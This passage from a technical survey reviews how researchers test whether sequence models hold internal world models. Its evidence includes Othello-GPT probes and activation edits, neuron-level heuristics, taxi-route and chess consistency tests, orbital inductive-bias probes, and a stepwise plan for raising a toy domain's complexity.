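The vector $v$ is the linear probe's direction for the desired fact, such as "D5 is mine". These are the average errors:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

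Vector addition is more convincing than gradient descent, which can search for any change that produces the desired probe output, including one that exploits the probe's quirks. With vector addition, the researcher uses a direction fixed in advance and chooses only its strength. The method's success also supports the labels "mine" and "yours", because the directions that describe the board well also control the model's moves.

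Researchers can also edit each square in turn to find which ones a prediction depends on. In the model trained on random games, Li and colleagues found that these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if good moves depend on more than legality.

### Activation patching, and how interventions mislead

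Activation patching is a way to intervene without a probe. Researchers run the model on two texts and save the activations. They then rerun it on the first text, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the second text. If the output moves towards the output for the second text, the replaced vector contained information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the information is.

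The patched vector is one the model actually produced, so it is less artificial than one edited along a probe direction. But it contains everything that differs between the two texts at that point. Two Othello games with different last moves usually also differ in several discs, so any of these differences could have changed the prediction. One control is to patch from a third game where the last move also differs but the disc in question is the same as in the first game.

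Cao and colleagues built suitable games for a related test, in which they read the board but did not patch it. From each of 1,000 positions, they played one move that flipped exactly one disc and another legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's raw score for who owned the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, which multiplies the odds by more than a million. The represented disc therefore changes when the update rule requires it, and a different last move alone does not explain the change.

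A failed intervention can wrongly suggest that a model does not use its representation. Hazineh and colleagues took two alternative moves from the same position and edited the model's activations after one move so that a probe read the board the other would have produced. Editing a single middle layer shifted the model's output toward its output for the other move, especially early in the game. Editing either of the last two layers had no effect, even though the probe was about 99.5% accurate there, probably because the board remains readable after the model has finished using it.

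They could also read the board from a model with only one layer, which chose a legal move about 95% of the time, but their edits did not change its moves as expected. They conclude that this model does not use the board. However, the probe's position suggests that the edit came after the model's only layer. If so, only the conversion to probabilities remained, and the test would have missed any use of the board within that layer. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to the edits much like the full-sized model.

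Backup copies of the information could also hide an effect. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second copy of the board by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. The later layers therefore probably have no second linear copy at the same move, though the vectors at earlier moves still contain information about the board.

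Some apparent failures are correct behaviour. If two separate lines make a move legal, changing a disc in one of them should not affect the prediction.

A successful intervention can also be misleading. A large edit may push the activations far from anything the model normally produces, or it may change the output directly, bypassing the model's calculation of legal moves. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control for the first problem. The scoring in the Othello experiments helps with both, because a crude disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly the right set of moves on thousands of different boards. The failure of edits in the last two layers is also evidence against a direct effect on the output, which should show up there.

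A successful edit shows that the board can control the moves, but the model may also have other ways to choose them. Nanda and colleagues converted the activations at every layer into move predictions and compared them with the board that the probe read. From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when the board had to be correct only on the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are surrounded by discs and many are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the board after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The model seems to combine the board with a faster method that doesn't need all of it.

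### A board or a collection of local rules

None of these experiments explains how the model computes the board or uses it to work out the legal moves. The model could apply one general procedure, as a short computer program would, or many rules that each cover a few squares. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that it uses many local rules, but they cannot rule out that it also has a general procedure.

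One example is a single neuron in the second layer, a unit in that layer's feed-forward step. It roughly follows the rule that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who has just moved. The rule ignores who owned B4 and C4 before, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make some move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that respond almost perfectly to a group of these arrangements, with F1 scores above 0.99. Neurons in three of the middle and later layers cover 75.2% of the arrangements at that standard. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful shortcut because a corner is never a legal move at the start of a game.

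Switching off the arrangement neurons has modest effects on the model's output. In the fourth to seventh layers, it lowered the probability of the relevant move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this reduction helps the model give every legal move the same probability.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a small decision tree for each neuron. The tree predicted how active the neuron would be from a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares and the last move. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. When they replaced such neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves well. Removing the neurons instead worsened its predictions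 much more.

They also tested whether the rules were as specific as they appeared. For each square, they switched off the neurons that should respond to one arrangement, such as a diagonal, and compared positions where that arrangement made the move legal with positions where a different one did. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when the matching arrangement made it legal and 0.031 when a different one did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching cases and 0.76% of the others. The neurons clearly do some of what their trees describe, but most moves kept a substantial part of their probability, so the model must have other mechanisms.

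These findings are compatible with the evidence for an internal board, because the probes and edits establish what the model represents, while the neuron studies describe how it calculates. Many of the rules take the board as their input. A typical rule responds when one square is empty, the next is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". Singh and colleagues therefore describe the model as applying rules to an internal linear board.

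The architecture also makes a large set of parallel rules a reasonable solution. A person would update the board once per move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and each layer can read only what earlier layers have computed. If the sixth layer completes the board for the previous move, only the seventh and eighth can use it to compute the board for the present move. The model therefore has to compute much of the board in parallel from incomplete results. As a reader commented on Lin and colleagues' post, even an ordinary program that checks legal moves performs a long series of local checks.

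The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the model has learned the rule of Othello in a compact form and applies it the same way everywhere on the board. It has separate neurons for separate squares, and some of their rules are only usually right, so one would expect it to fail on unusual boards where several rules go wrong together. Lin and colleagues suggest that this might explain the 0.01% of its moves that are illegal, but they did not check.

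The model may also represent parts of the board less well when they do not affect the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask why it represents those parts at all. They distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given move:

- The feature helps predict the next move.
- Later positions read the feature through attention and use it for their own predictions.
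- The same weights process every position, so a calculation that is useful at one move also runs at others.

The first of these, the direct push, only helps the model represent squares that affect the next legal moves. Rofin and colleagues measured how strongly each one pushed the model towards its final representation during training. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the direct push was indistinguishable from zero, and most of the total came from the shared weights. The total was also smaller for these squares, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 10.1, compared with 12.1 to 19.1 for the others. This could explain why tests of coherence, which compare a model's behaviour across different sequences, find weaknesses on boards that have the same legal moves but different discs.

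### Larger models, several rule sets and illegal moves

The original experiments used one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello, particularly when they had few games to learn from.

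Yuan and Søgaard measured how well a linear map could align the activations of one model with those of another, and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They did not repeat the board probes or the edits. Their result seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, though they regard it as stronger. Two models could have similar activations because both record the same moves. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and after training on that many random games they still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The study does show that legal play does not depend on one architecture, but it does not establish whether the larger models have the same board and use it in the same way.

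In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once. The games share a board but can differ in starting position, legal moves or update rule. In one variant, only the two end discs of an enclosed line change colour. In another, enclosed discs disappear, and a player can move next to any of their own discs. A third has the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the words for the squares. The models were the same size as Othello-GPT and were trained on 20 million games of each kind. All scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is ideal prediction.

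Each pair of games largely shared one representation of the board. A probe direction from ordinary Othello could edit the board of another game almost as well as a direction trained on that game. With scrambled words, the directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of only 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. When the researchers gave the model an ordinary game and rotated its activations at any single layer except the last, its predictions in the scrambled vocabulary were nearly perfect. This is good evidence that the board representation is more than a record of particular words, since the two vocabularies assign different words to the same squares.

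Sometimes the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For example, if an enclosed line has three discs, ordinary Othello flips all three, while the first variant leaves the middle one alone. The ideal prediction then depends on both boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the model represented both, mostly with shared directions, but used more distinct ones for squares where the boards were likely to differ. They traced the choice between the games to the feed-forward steps of layers 4 and 5 and one attention head in layer 5.

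Before any edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Pushing these three components towards ordinary Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing the components towards the variant lowered it to 1%. Pushing a different attention head in layer 5 left the share unchanged. The model can therefore use one board representation with two update rules, and a small part of the network largely determines which rule it follows.

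The model did not keep track of both boards when this was rarely useful. In the variant where discs disappear, only about 19 of 20 million random games would still be possible in ordinary Othello by move 10. On long sequences that fit both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while a probe for the variant's board fell to about 67%. Pushing the second layer towards the variant raised the variant probe's accuracy to 77%. A probe can therefore fail on a state that the model can represent, if the model has interpreted the text differently. These results all come from equal mixtures of two games, so it is unclear how a model would handle many rule sets or a very uneven mixture.

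Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in legal games with moves that were illegal for one of three reasons: the square was already occupied, the move enclosed no discs, or the move would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at the new move distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe, which also had to identify the reason a move was illegal, was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

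Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without any labels. They measured how far the activations moved from each move to the next, $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$, and compared this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. The steps tended to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. Their detector compared the four steps from a move onwards with the four steps before that move. Its AUC was 0.68 with the plain activations and 0.75 with features from the best of eight sparse autoencoders. Both scores are better than chance, but the detector is not reliable enough to monitor a game. At the threshold they chose for the plain activations, it flagged 37% of the legal moves they used for comparison.

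Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games, so the activations after an illegal move might differ just because such moves are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity could be enough to separate legal from illegal moves, but it less easily explains how the second probe distinguished the three violations. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations along these directions, so it remains unknown whether they affect the model's predicted moves.

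## Testing the implied world model through behaviour: taxi routes and chess

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and almost all of the moves Othello-GPT predicts are legal. Neither result shows that its whole internal model of the game is right. A probe checks only the facts that researchers chose to label, and legal moves are weak evidence because the same next move is legal in many different states.

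Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show how weak it is to test a model only by whether its moves are legal. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 can make an illegal move only when some column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7 \approx 99.3\%$. The model therefore passes the test almost perfectly without containing any information about the board.

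Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has fully recovered the world model if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every possible history. But a model that is nearly right about next tokens can still have a badly wrong world model. Researchers can expose these errors by testing longer continuations, without looking at activations.

### Same state, same continuations

A world with a finite number of states and a fixed update rule is a finite automaton. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, defines the states of such a world by what can happen next. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The smallest automaton that describes the world has exactly one state for each group.

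Write $q(s)$ for the state that a history $s$ reaches and $L(s)$ for its valid continuations. Two conditions follow:

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \Rightarrow L(s_1) = L(s_2), \qquad q(s_1) \neq q(s_2) \Rightarrow L(s_1) \neq L(s_2).$$

Two histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. If two histories reach different states, some continuation must be valid after one and invalid after the other.

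Vafa and colleagues turn each condition into a score. In their main experiments, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The compression score uses pairs of histories that reach the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories, and 0 otherwise.

The distinction scores use pairs of histories that lead to different states. For each pair, researchers find the shortest continuations that separate the states, meaning those that are valid after the first history but become invalid at the last token after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the first history but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that actually separate the states.

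For a worked example, take a printer whose tray holds two sheets and starts full. The text lists two kinds of event. "Print" uses one sheet and is possible only if there is paper, while "refill" fills the tray and is always possible. With one sheet or two, both events can come next, so a single token cannot separate these states. The continuation "print, print" can, because it requires two sheets. "Print" on its own separates either state from an empty tray. Here are two histories for each state:

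| State | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Two sheets | refill | print, print, refill |
| One sheet | print | print, print, refill, print |
| Empty | print, print | refill, print, print |

Model A never allows two prints in a row. It treats both histories for each state alike, so its compression score is 3/3. But it rejects "print, print" even when the tray is full, and it rejects "print" when one sheet is left. Of the three pairs of states, it separates only a full tray from an empty one, so its distinction recall is 1/3.

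Model B acts as if a refill adds only one sheet. After "print, print, refill", it allows one more print, though it allows two after "refill" alone. The histories for one sheet fail similarly, and only those for the empty tray pass, so compression is 1/3. Its recall is 1/2 for two sheets against one, 1 for two sheets against none, and 1/2 for one sheet against none, an average of 2/3. Neither model prints from an empty tray, so both would get a perfect score for legal next tokens.

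### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to models trained on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N" or "SE". The state is the current intersection and the destination.

They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the streets' lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. The models produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origins and destinations. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Nearly all of the models' next turns were valid, and linear probes could usually read the current intersection. The new scores were much less flattering:

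| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores of the two shortest-path models have more than one possible cause. Valid but roundabout turns rarely appear in their training data, so a good predictor may give such a turn a probability below 1% even if it represents the street correctly. This explanation does not apply to the random-walk model, because its training data includes all kinds of valid turns. Its compression score was 100% when the test compared only single next turns, but 50% when the test compared longer continuations.

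The compression score is also strict, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and gave the pair a score of 0 if there was a single disagreement. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of causing a disagreement, the average score would be 0.50. The random-walk model may therefore be wrong about only a small share of continuations.

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route was valid. When a route took an impossible turn, they added the false street that let the route continue longest, within limits on the length and number of streets. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

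As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips. But the control only changed single directions, and did not imitate a driver who has the right map but loses track of the current intersection. That driver's later turns would also look like impossible streets.

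The last test was detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random valid one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. (They overrode individual turns rather than closing streets, as press accounts suggest.) These are the shares of routes that stayed valid and arrived:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
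| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path models had learned to give directions without learning a map they could use after a wrong turn. The random-walk model handled wrong turns well despite its compression score of 0.50, which is another reason not to read that score as the share of the map the model has right.

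Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of each model's moves with other legal ones, only 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97% of the random-game model's. The random-game model, whose internal board researchers could successfully read and edit, therefore also passes this behavioural test.

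### Chess: from legal moves to adversarial games

Chess has a richer state than Othello. It includes the piece on each square, whose turn it is, and whether each player may still castle, which depends on earlier moves. Toshniwal and colleagues introduced chess as a test for language models in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They write each move as its starting and ending squares, such as "e2e4", with one token for each square. If a prompt stops after "e2", the model's next token shows where it would move the piece on that square. Whether the move is legal depends on which piece is there and what is in its way, so the prompt works rather like a probe, but without a trained classifier.

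In 2024 Adam Karvonen used probes to look for the state of the board and the players' skill in the activations of models trained on chess transcripts. Skill complicates the compression test because two games can reach the same position through strong and weak play, and a good predictor should then predict different moves. If the test uses a 1% threshold, the predictor could fail by giving a bad but legal move a probability below 1% in only one of the games.

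Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using only prompts. They gave it the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting position. To score its answer, they sampled sequences of four legal moves from the model's position and checked whether those moves were also legal from the true one. Counting correct squares would be misleading, since a board with a missing king is more than 98% correct but makes no sense as a chess position.

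The share that were legal fell from about 60% after five moves of a game to 1.5% for the longest games, which Harang and colleagues cut off after 50 moves. If the chance of staying legal were the same at each of the four steps, it would be 88% per step after five moves and 35% for the longest games. The result depends on the prompt, and the researchers note that a model might track the board but fail to write it down correctly.

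In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026), Balogh and Jelasity deliberately looked for a model's weaknesses. They wrote programs that play white against a model using only legal moves. A program wins if the model's most probable reply is ever illegal. One illegal reply proves that the model does not always follow the rules, so the test needs no probability threshold.

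The strongest program looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it finds the illegal reply that the model would consider most probable, and it plays the move that makes this probability highest. Another program plays at random. A third plays the move that causes the largest error when a linear probe decodes the board. If the model chose its moves from the decoded board, increasing the probe's error should be a good way to cause illegal moves.

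The researchers trained 24 transformers on six sets of games, with four training objectives. The models trained on the largest sets predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The table shows the share of 1,000 games in which each program forced an illegal move from two models trained on next-token prediction. One learned from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on Lichess, a chess website.

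| White's strategy | Random-game model | Human-game model, familiar openings | Human-game model, 30 random moves by each player first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |
| Play at random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Confuse the board probe | 54% | about 6% | 25% |

The model trained on human games looks much more reliable, but only when the game starts from a familiar position. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it concentrates its predictions on a few strong moves and so tends to stay in positions like those in its training data. Some failures may also come from game length alone. Training games had at most 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained to predict the full distribution of legal moves, became unreliable soon after move 150.

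They conclude that the decoded board had no causal role in most of the models' predictions. The attack on the probe was usually weaker than random play, and training the model and a board probe together barely reduced illegal moves. When the attack did work, the probe had usually still decoded the board well enough to rule out the model's illegal move, at least in models trained on large datasets. In the human-game model, only 19% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

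They also compared the direction in the activations that would most improve the probe's reading with the direction that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular on average. This fits their conclusion, though the average alignment could also be near zero because positive and negative alignments cancelled out.

However, these probes all read the last layer, where edits had no effect in Othello either. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations, so their evidence counts against a causal role for the board representation in the last layer but does not show whether the models use one in an earlier layer.

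The benchmark *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, May 2026) instead tests how well various networks track the game state when they are trained on the correct answers. The training data comes from 10 million human games. After every move, the network must predict 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for facts such as castling rights and move counts. The main score is state exact match.

The largest networks, with 35 to 43 million weights, got 99.95% to 99.99% of states right in new human games and 96.60% to 99.03% right in random games of the same lengths. Accuracy fell further in full-length random games, where one recurrent network dropped from 98.71% to 61.19% and the best result was about 80%, failures that tests on human games alone would have missed.

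The benchmark shows that even networks trained directly on state labels can learn an update rule that works mainly on familiar positions and lengths. Because the networks learn from these labels, the benchmark does not show whether next-token prediction leads a network to track the board.

### Which structure a model generalises by

A model could represent a state correctly but ignore it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning system to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. In a domain with a finite number of states, the test has four steps:

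1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 histories with the labels of the states they reach.
3. Have it predict the labels of new histories.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.

If the model generalises by state, two histories that reach the same state should always get the same prediction. Predictions for histories that reach different states should agree only as often as expected by chance. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

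A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703 for same-state pairs and 0.624 for different-state pairs. A transformer given the same fine-tuning without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves had not made the model more likely to generalise according to the board state. But the pretrained model was much better at learning which player had more discs, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 75.4%, so pretraining had made at least some facts about the board easier to learn.

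Vafa and colleagues found that the model tended to give similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves. The different-state score was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that training puts less pressure on a model to represent squares that do not affect the next move.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in new orbits. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

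In a larger experiment, they used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they replaced the transformer with a simple method with access to the true state, the program found Newton's law in all five.

The researchers included two known forces from each test system in the training data, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and a model might therefore be unable to infer the force from positions alone. The model then only had to infer how the force depends on distance.

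A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the model under test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, using a linear probe to read the forces from the frozen model. They report that force was readable before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning damaged the representation. The fine-tuned model discarded changing quantities such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Across their experiments on orbits and fluids, probes of frozen models reached correlations above 0.90 with the true physical quantities on unfamiliar systems, while correlations in tests that adapted the model could fall to about 0.05.

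This objection weakens the claim that the original model contained no information about force. It does not refute the claim that the model failed to use that information when learning a new task, which is what the inductive-bias test measures. The representation could be present but inert, in Lepori and colleagues' terms. But if another fine-tuning method preserved it, the failure would reflect the training procedure more than what the model had learned.

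In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the model lacked Newton's law and attribute this to its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token with a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols. Even after training, a linear probe on these vectors explained only about 86% of the variance in the coordinates, and this imprecision makes distances hard to calculate. The result is in tension with Internò and colleagues' finding that force was readable, though later layers might have represented position more accurately than the token vectors do.

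Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which calculates the next position from the current and previous ones. With a longer history, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler's laws would suggest, and this gave more accurate predictions.

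The absence of Newton's law is therefore not evidence that a model has no world model. Several descriptions of a world can predict the same data, and researchers who test for one may miss another. The ellipse would still be little help with a new question about forces, so the original test identifies a real limitation.

### Tests for models with closed activations

Companies often let researchers use a model without giving them access to its activations. Several of these tests are still possible, depending on what else the company provides:

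| Test | Access required |
|---|---|
| Legal next moves, random detours, writing out the chess position | Output text |
| Same-state and different-state scores | Token probabilities, or output text for a version that uses prompts |
| Search for moves that provoke an illegal reply | Token probabilities |
| Inductive-bias test | Fine-tuning, or output text for a small version with examples in the prompt |
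| Board probes, attacks on a decoded board, edits to the state | Activations |

To test models through prompts, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. They gave a model two different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether each of five further statements could be true. The model failed on that pair if any answer differed between the two sets. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The best compression score among eight models was 0.53.

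Occasional reasoning errors could explain much of this. If a model gave the wrong answer at random 16% of the time, the two answers would agree on all five statements for only about 21% of pairs. The score shows that GPT-4's answers were inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had the wrong set of arrangements or made mistakes checking statements against the right one.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbital test on three 2025 models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked the model to fill in the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law. All three models had certainly encountered that law in their training data, so they probably failed either to recognise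 that it applied or to carry out the calculation, but a test based only on output cannot show which.

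## Raising the complexity of a domain in steps

The moves of an Othello game determine everything about the board, but ordinary text leaves most of a situation unsaid. A story may never mention what is in a drawer, or that a chest cannot fit inside a key. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues that this is one reason the Othello results do not carry over to English. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper because the game consists only of symbols, but they cannot sweep a floor that way. Spiegel sees no reason to think that a description in words could give a complete picture of the physical world.

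Spiegel also suggests how a model could write sensible sentences without such a picture. People who know how big things are can see what is wrong with "The fridge is in the apple". A model could instead put "the fridge" and "the apple" in separate grammatical categories and learn a rule that allows the apple to be in the fridge but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a rule like this for every sensible combination.

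Spiegel is right that an experiment on Othello shows nothing by itself about English. The two differ in many ways, but researchers can add these differences to a controlled domain one at a time to find out where a probe or an intervention stops working. They can also test the word-rule explanation, because a model that relied on a separate rule for each pair of nouns should fail on pairs that never appeared together in its training data.

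### Nine properties to vary

Each step in complexity changes one property of a domain and keeps the rest fixed. The table shows nine such changes to the example of a book, a cup and a key in four boxes.

| Property | Change to the box example |
|---|---|
| Number of entities | Add a fourth object, which raises the number of states from 125 to 625 |
| Number of events | Lengthen the histories from 5 events to 20 |
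| Depth of dependence between facts | "Put the key in the box that holds the cup" |
| Chance | A coin toss decides which box the key goes into |
| Hidden information | The opening sentence leaves out the cup's location |
| Vocabulary | Draw the three objects from a list of 100 |
| Variety of wording | "The key goes in box 1" as well as "Put the key into box 1" |
| Unstated consequences | "Empty box 1 into box 3", which moves objects without naming them |
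| Outside knowledge | "Leave the ice cube in box 2 overnight", after which the box holds water |

Changing the wording doesn't change the simulator or its labels, but adding a fourth object adds states, and adding a coin toss changes the update rule. When chance or hidden information leaves several states possible, the right label is a belief state, a probability distribution over those states. Outside knowledge is the hardest property to control, because nobody knows exactly what a pretrained model has already learned about a topic such as ice.

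A step meant to change one property can easily change two. Random chess games differ from human games in both positions and length, so Walker and Lyons also tested random games of the same lengths as human games.

Comparisons between ready-made domains rarely isolate such differences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to predict how a text environment would respond to an action. Its predictions were exactly right 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, 98.6% in ScienceWorld, 70.6% in TextWorld, 79.1% in a simulated online shop and 48.9% in a collection of software tools. These scores alone cannot show how much the open-endedness of each environment affected accuracy, because the tests also differed in other ways. The model received a full description of the starting state only in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the number of training examples ranged from 40,000 to 160,000. In TextWorld,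 a response with the right facts in different words counted as wrong.

### Old probes and fresh probes

A stepwise test repeats the same procedure each time the domain changes:

1. Change one property. If only the wording changes, write the same histories again, so that every story has a twin with identical labels.
2. Check that the model can still do the task, with a pass mark set in advance.
3. Run the old probe, without retraining it, on activations from the new version.
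4. Train a fresh probe on the new version, with the same amount of data and the same controls.
5. Edit the activations along the old probe's directions and check whether the model's answers change as they should.

Researchers need to test all versions of the domain on the same model. Two models trained separately could represent the state equally well but in different directions, and a probe trained on one would then fail on the other for reasons unrelated to the domain's complexity. Researchers can use one pretrained model throughout or train a single model on a mixture of all the versions.

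The behavioural check has to come first because wording alone can make a model fail. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of problems about variables whose values change. Each problem comes in six formats with the same underlying structure. On the easiest problems, small pretrained models were almost perfect when the text followed the format of RULER, an existing benchmark for long texts, but close to chance when the same problems described cells in a spreadsheet. A researcher who tried only the spreadsheet version would have concluded that these models could not do the task.

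The combination of results suggests what has happened:

| Model's answers | Old probe | Fresh probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accurate | Accurate | The model represents the state in the same way in both versions |
| Right | Inaccurate | Accurate | The state is in different directions, layers or tokens, or the fresh probe relies on word cues |
| Right | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model works out the answer only when it reaches the question, or the probe cannot read the format |
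| Wrong | Accurate | Accurate | The state is readable but the model does not use it, or it misreads the question |
| Wrong | Inaccurate | Accurate | The fresh probe probably computes the state from a record of the words |
| Wrong | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The version is too hard for this model, which says little about stronger ones |

An old probe can fail even when the two versions have a lot in common. In MetaOthello, the probe directions for the ordinary and scrambled vocabularies lined up only after a rotation, so it makes sense to look for a rotation before concluding that the model represents the two versions separately. Even when an old probe works, the intervention is still needed to check that the model uses the state.

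### A five-step plan for the box example

The table shows one event from the earlier box history in five versions of increasing difficulty. Just before the event, the book is in box 3, the key is alone in box 1 and the cup is absent.

| Version | Text of the event |
|---|---|
| Symbols | MOVE KEY 1 3 . |
| Template | Move the key from box 1 to box 3. |
| Varied wording | The key comes out of box 1 and goes into box 3. |
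| Implied event | Empty box 1 into box 3. |
| Story with distractions | Omar remembers a spare key at home, listens to the rain for a while and empties box 1 into box 3. |

In every version, the book and the key end up in box 3, and the probe reads the vector at the full stop. The varied version needs a few dozen phrasings, some of which appear only in the test stories.

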